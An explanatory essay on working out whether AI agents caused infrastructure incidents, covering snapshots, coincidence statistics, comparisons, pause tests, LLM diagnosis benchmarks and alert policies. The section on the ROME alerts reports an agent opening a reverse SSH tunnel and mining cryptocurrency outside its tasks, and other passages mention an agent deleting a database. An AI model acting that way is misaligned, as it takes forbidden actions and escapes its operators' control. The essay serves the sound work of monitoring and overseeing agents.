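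The access graph can make snapshots faster. If `report-agent` can reach only 40 of the 20,000 resources, the company can take a snapshot of just those 40 in two seconds. This works only if the graph is complete. A snapshot limited in this way would have missed the PocketOS volume unless someone had already found the token in the file.

Taking a snapshot can also change the state. In InfraBench's database recovery task, the data agents needed was in a log of recent writes, and opening the database could discard that log. Agents in 13 of the 18 configurations made this kind of mistake at least once. A monitoring program that opened the database to count its rows could do the same damage, so it is safer to copy the files first and examine the copy.

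### Effects that appear only after a restart

Many programs read their settings only when they start. An agent can therefore break a settings file or change a password the program uses with no visible effect until the program restarts, perhaps days later. A check of the service five minutes after the change would pass, but a before-and-after comparison would show that the file or password had changed.

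An agent can fix a running program's settings without changing the saved configuration file. The service then works until the program next loads the file, when the fault returns. A snapshot that includes only saved files would not show the agent's change. Recording both the running and saved settings solves much of this problem, because a difference between them is a warning even if nobody knows which is right.

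Restarting the service is the most direct test, and Gao and colleagues could do it freely because nobody depended on their systems. The shop can't restart its orders database on a Monday morning to check an agent's work. It could restart a test copy, but the copy would need to include the programs that connect to the database, since the changed password broke the dashboard and not the database. For programs missing from the copy, the shop can keep Monday's list of differences until each program next restarts.

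## Deciding whether the agent caused the change

An engineer at the shop may learn from Monday's list of differences that the `reporting` role changed at 9:04, and from the website's measurements that the checkout slowed down at 9:06. The timing alone does not show that the role change caused the slowdown. At a company with busy agents, some agent will have changed something shortly before almost every incident, including incidents that agents had nothing to do with.

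### How often the timing matches by chance

Suppose a large company's agents make 2,000 changes a day at random times. A day has 1,440 minutes, so the average number of changes in any five minutes is

2,000 × 5 / 1,440 = 6.94

If the changes are independent of each other and come at a steady average rate, the number in five minutes follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of none is e^−6.94, or about 0.1%. So

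chance of at least one change = 1 − e^−6.94 = 99.9%

An engineer who looks back five minutes from an incident will nearly always find an agent's change, even if agents never cause incidents.

The result is very different if she counts only changes that touch the affected service. If these are 1% of the total, there are 20 a day:

20 × 5 / 1,440 = 0.069

chance of at least one relevant change = 1 − e^−0.069 = 6.7%

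Real agents spread their changes less evenly. If they make all 20 relevant changes during an eight-hour working day, the chance of a coincidental match for an incident in those hours rises to 19%. A shorter window reduces such matches. With AgentSight's half-second limit, about 1.2% of incidents would follow any of the 2,000 changes by coincidence, but an overloaded database usually takes longer than half a second to slow down.

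These figures apply to incidents that no agent caused. To work out the chance that an agent caused a particular incident, the engineer also needs to know what share of incidents agents cause. Suppose they cause 100 of every 1,000 incidents on this service, always within five minutes of a relevant change. About 60 of the other 900 will also fall within five minutes of a relevant change, by coincidence. If an incident matches a relevant change, the chance that an agent caused it is therefore 100 in 160, or about 62%. If the engineer counts every agent's changes, 899 of the 900 will match too, and the chance is 10%, the same as before she checked for a match.

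### Identifiers and dependency paths

The simplest way to get better evidence than timing alone is to use a shared identifier, such as a trace ID in a slow query. The trace ID shows which session sent the query, but not whether the query slowed anyone down.

*FIRE* (Nadgowda, Mitra et al., 2026) describes how Meta uses identifiers in this way. Meta tests new code for its recommendation systems by sending it recorded user requests, and some of the code's calls go to services that real users depend on. These experiments aren't AI agents, but Meta likewise needs to know whether automated activity has harmed a shared service. In one case, new code sent badly formed data to a prediction service and left its machines unable to work until someone restarted them. Meta now has a detector that searches the prediction service's error records for requests from each running experiment, so it can stop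 the faulty experiment and leave the others running.

The detector is only as precise as those records. If the service processes requests in batches and records one error for the whole batch, every experiment in the batch appears to have caused it. Identification also works best for the program that called the service directly, and gets worse as requests pass through more services.

A known dependency path narrows the search further. A change to a setting can't have slowed the checkout if neither the checkout nor anything it relies on ever read that setting. Meta uses this idea to choose which experiments to run, by checking which configuration files a service has recently read. Nadgowda and colleagues also tried checking individual settings, using records of 775 past changes, and ruled out 72.3% of the changes that the file-level check had kept. In the last week of data, the service later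 read 1.7% of the settings that the finer check had ruled out. The finer check is a good way to save computer time, but an investigator should keep the excluded changes in case none of the remaining ones explains the incident.

### Whether the delay follows the agent's activity

If agents are slowing a database, more agent activity should mean longer delays. The earlier queue formula predicts how long the delays should be for a database that can handle 100 requests a second and receives 70 from shoppers.

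| Agents' requests per second | Expected mean response time |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33 ms |
| 10 | 50 ms |
| 20 | 100 ms |
| 25 | 200 ms |

If response times move up and down this curve several times in a morning, coincidence is unlikely. If they stay at 200 milliseconds long after the agents have dropped to 10 requests a second, something else is probably responsible.

A third factor can still drive both the agent's activity and the change. Managers ask for reports on Monday morning, when shoppers are also busy, so agent activity and response times would rise together even if the agents used a different database. *Causal Software Engineering* (2026) lists time of day, the mix of traffic, automatic scaling and other configuration changes made at the same time among such factors. It proposes logging each change together with the effect its maker expects. This would help here because an engineer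 who recorded in advance which measurement should move couldn't later pick whichever graph makes the agent look most responsible.

A change in the infrastructure can also cause the agent's activity. If someone asks an agent to find out why a database is slow, the agent will send the database more queries because of the slowdown. Measurements every few seconds would show whether query volume or response time rose first, but hourly averages would not.

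This test works for overload but poorly for crashes, because an agent that sends very little traffic can still disable a machine with one badly formed request.

### Comparison with a similar service

Suppose the orders database's mean response time rises from 33 to 200 milliseconds on Monday morning. The shop's customer accounts database serves the same shoppers, but the agents don't use it. Its mean rises from 33 to 40 milliseconds.

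rise in the orders database: 200 − 33 = 167 ms

rise in the accounts database: 40 − 33 = 7 ms

left to explain: 167 − 7 = 160 ms

Economists call this method difference in differences. It assumes that, without the agents, the orders database would have slowed by the same 7 milliseconds as the accounts database.

That assumption fails if one database was closer to its limit. Suppose the accounts database can handle 60 requests a second and normally gets 30, which also gives a mean of 33 milliseconds. A sixth more shoppers would bring it to 35 requests a second and a mean of 40 milliseconds. The same increase would take the orders database from 70 requests a second to about 82 and raise its mean to 55 milliseconds, even if agents added no load. That leaves about 145 milliseconds to explain.

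The comparison also fails if the agents affect both databases. If the two share a disk and the agents caused 5 of the accounts database's 7 milliseconds, the subtraction wrongly removes those 5 milliseconds, and the right answer is 165 milliseconds. In the worst case, the agents slow both databases equally and the comparison shows no effect. Nadgowda and colleagues warn of the same problem in Meta's experiments, where the old and new versions of the code can call the same service, so harm from the new version may appear in the old version's measurements.

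Even a fair comparison doesn't prove that the agent caused the difference. The 160 milliseconds include the effects of everything that affected the orders database but not the accounts database, such as a backup that overran. It helps to check the gap between the two databases on earlier Mondays. If it often reached 100 milliseconds before the shop had agents, 160 is not very surprising.

### Pausing or replaying the action

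Pausing the agent gives stronger evidence because the engineer chooses when to do it. If the database recovers within a minute, that is only moderate evidence that the agent caused the slowdown, since people tend to step in when a service is at its worst and many slowdowns end by themselves.

Repeating the pause at random times deals with this. Suppose the engineer divides 100 minutes into ten equal periods and picks five at random for the agent to be paused. There are 252 ways to choose five periods from ten, so if the agent has no effect, the chance that the paused periods are the five fastest is 1 in 252, or about 0.4%. The periods have to be long enough for queues to clear, or delays from an active period will carry over into the next pause. Few shops would let an agent slow their checkout five more times for the test, so this method is more practical for mild slowdowns or on a test copy.

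If a problem continues while the agent is paused, the agent may still have caused it by making a lasting change. The dashboard that lost its password, for example, would stay broken however long the agent was paused. In such cases, the engineer has to reverse the change and see whether the service recovers.

Sometimes pausing the agent stops the problem even though the agent is only part of the cause. At Meta, a ranking service had a fault that crashed it when certain requests timed out. Ordinary traffic rarely triggered the fault, but experiments sent enough of those requests to crash machines repeatedly. Stopping the experiments removed that load, and engineers fixed the fault separately. The crashes required both the experiments and the fault, so ending the investigation when the experiments stopped would have been a mistake.

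Replaying an action on a copy of the system, with and without the suspect change, avoids risk to real users. Meta's platform sends the same recorded requests to the old and new code on matching machines and randomises which version gets each request first. But replay alters timing, so requests that originally succeeded can fail when replayed.

An agent's action may also have caused the trouble even if replaying it causes none, for example because the original ran under a heavier load. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *Cloud-OpsBench* that the same deliberate fault can differ in severity, length and reach from one run to the next. They prepared 800 faults for a test system and discarded 46 that they couldn't get to produce stable, diagnosable symptoms.

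### The ROME alerts

Researchers at Alibaba faced this kind of question while training ROME, a model for running agents. According to their technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), the company's cloud firewall reported a burst of violations from the training servers early one morning. Some were attempts to reach internal systems, and some of the traffic resembled cryptocurrency mining.

The team first treated this as an ordinary security incident, such as a break-in or a badly configured network. The violations then recurred intermittently over several training runs, with no clear pattern in time. The researchers compared the firewall's timestamps with system records and records of training episodes, in which the agent attempts a task. They found that the unusual traffic "consistently coincided" with particular episodes in which the agent had used tools and run code. The model's logs for those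 episodes showed it starting the tool calls that led to the traffic.

In the most serious case, the agent had opened a reverse SSH tunnel from an Alibaba server to an outside address. This is an outgoing connection that lets the outside computer send commands to the server, so a firewall that blocks only incoming connections won't stop it. The agent had also used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency, and neither action was part of any task it had been given.

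The matching alone is hard to assess because the report's account of the incident doesn't give the number of alerts, the time window or the share of other episodes that had no alerts. Agents in training presumably use tools and run code most of the time, so nearly any alert would coincide with some episode of that kind. The logs are much better evidence because they connect particular commands with the traffic those commands would produce. Together with the repeated matches, they make it likely that the agent was the source of the traffic.

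The report also suggests that reinforcement learning led the model to behave this way spontaneously. That claim needs different evidence, such as a comparison of the model on the same tasks before and after that training, which the account doesn't include. The account also doesn't explain how the researchers ruled out instructions hidden in a file or software package that the agent had read. The research team and Alibaba did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026).

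### Asking a language model to find the cause

Matching thousands of alerts with logs by hand takes days, so companies increasingly use language models to do it. Hugging Face discovered its July intrusion through automated triage, which used a language model to pick out likely problems from routine activity in security records. The company's analysis agents then rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoys. This shows that the approach can work, but Hugging Face didn't publish how many false alarms the triage raises or how many mistakes the analysis agents made, so we don't know how reliable it is.

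Benchmark results are less encouraging. For *Cloud-OpsBench*, Wang and colleagues created 754 faults in two demonstration systems, an online shop and a train booking service, and saved what an engineer could have observed during each one. Eleven models then investigated the saved incidents, and each had to name both the faulty component and the type of fault to succeed. The best success rate was 78% on the shop and 68% on the booking service, and the averages were 59% and 49%.

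Models did worst on the faults that most resemble an overloaded database. In the hardest group of faults for the booking service, which included overloaded processors and slow networks, GPT-5 solved none and the best model solved 29%. Parts of the system could look healthy while the delay spread through many services. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer models may do better, but these results don't support letting a model decide alone why a checkout is slow.

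A correct answer can also lack support. GPT-5 named the right cause without collecting all the necessary evidence in 33.1% of the shop cases, almost half of its correct answers there. The researchers checked 100 such investigations from three models. In 73, the model had stopped at a revealing error message without tracing it to its source, and in 22 it had guessed from ambiguous evidence. In the other five, it had reached the answer by a valid route that the scoring missed. A lucky guess gets full marks on a benchmark, but an engineer deciding whether to shut down an agent can only tell it from a well-supported answer by checking the evidence.

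In *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, Gopal and Krishnan (2026) used a harder benchmark, OpenRCA, in which half an hour of records can fill 2 gigabytes. They noticed that OpenRCA's own agent tended to choose the first anomaly it found. Their system, running on GPT-5.2, at first had a similar rule favouring the earliest anomaly, and it solved 11 of 78 cases on one set of services. Removing only that rule produced a net gain of eight cases. The gain could be chance, but it fits the earlier calculation, since something unusual nearly always comes first.

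Knowledge of the particular system helped more. Gopal and Krishnan had a model study past incidents with known causes and write rules for telling one fault from another. With these rules, the diagnostic system solved 28 of the 78 cases (36%) on services that hadn't supplied the examples. A company would need a collection of correctly solved incidents to do the same, and few companies will have many incidents involving agents yet.

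Models can miss the change an investigator is looking for. In an example from *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), file uploads failed after a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes requests among servers. The model's answer correctly identified uploads as affected, but attributed the failure to a vague problem with a "backend service, API, or database". The answer still received a high automatic score, which was based on shared wording.

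Rebuilding a whole chain of events is harder than naming one cause. In *CyberClear*, Chen, Huo and colleagues (2026) gave agents the logs from 450 staged attacks and asked for a graph of what had happened. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best system, which Chen and colleagues built themselves, scored 0.89 for describing single steps but 0.65 for getting the order and causes right across several steps. They used language models to write the reference answers, which security experts reviewed, and to mark the results, so small differences between scores mean little.

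One of their examples shows a typical mistake. In the logs, a Python program started a shell, which separately started two commands, `stty` and `chmod`. An agent system running on GPT-5.6 Terra linked `stty` to `chmod`, as if the first had led to the second, and left out the shell's part in starting `stty`. A process tree would have corrected both errors, so it is sensible to check a model's proposed links against one.

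Models may also flag problems too readily. Wang and colleagues, who built MINOS to trace intrusions backwards, found that a single model often classified harmless events as malicious. MINOS therefore uses one model to argue that an event is malicious, another to argue that it is harmless, and a third to decide. An engineer could investigate incidents the same way, using one model to argue that the agent caused the slowdown and another to look for other causes, such as a backup, a sale or a faulty disk. Shah and Kathrotia note that attackers can manipulate telemetry to mislead the models that analyse it, so the verdict could still be wrong.

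### From an alert to a decision

Someone often has to act before the cause is certain. Whether to pause an agent depends on what the pause costs as well as on the evidence:

pause if (chance the agent is responsible × loss the pause would prevent) > cost of the pause

If a late revenue report costs the shop $50 and a slow checkout would lose it $1,000 in sales, pausing the agent is worthwhile when the chance that it caused the slowdown is above 5%, so even the 10% from the start of this section would be enough. Permanently removing the agent's access or restoring an old copy of a database costs far more and should wait for better evidence.

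Meta's monitors work on this principle. Over three months, they stopped about 5% of the experiments on one ranking service. About 81% of those stops came from a detector that counts crashes in the prediction service but can't determine whether the experiment caused them. Meta evidently would rather stop some harmless experiments than let a harmful one continue.

An alert needs a threshold so that people don't have to debate each graph. Suppose a monitor checks response times every minute and wrongly reports a problem in 1% of checks. That is about 14 false alarms a day:

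1,440 × 0.01 = 14.4

If it raises an alert only after two bad checks in a row, and the errors are independent, the number falls to about one a week:

1,440 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.14 a day

Real spikes often last longer than a minute, so the improvement would be smaller. Meta's detectors also require several bad checks in a row and ignore the period when an experiment is starting up. These precautions delay the stop. The median time from the first bad check to the stop was 62 seconds for detectors of a service's general health and 121 seconds for those that identify the experiment. The PocketOS agent deleted a database in nine seconds, so a company has to block or delay that kind of action in advance.

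The alert also needs an owner, a named person or team who must respond. The intruders moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. At the shop, the database team would notice the slow checkout, but a different team runs the agent. Unless the alert has an owner, each team may reasonably assume the other is handling it.

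Finally, the owner needs authority to stop the agent before anyone has established the cause. OpenAI's responders traced the June alert to the right evaluation and still let it run. The shop could give its database team written permission to suspend the agent's account whenever checkout latency stays above 150 milliseconds for two minutes. This is much easier if the agent has its own account, because suspending the shared `reporting` account would also cut off the sales dashboard. The team must also be able to cancel the agent's running queries and scheduled jobs. If the team only freezes an agent that holds a lock on the stock table, every shopper who needs that table will keep waiting.
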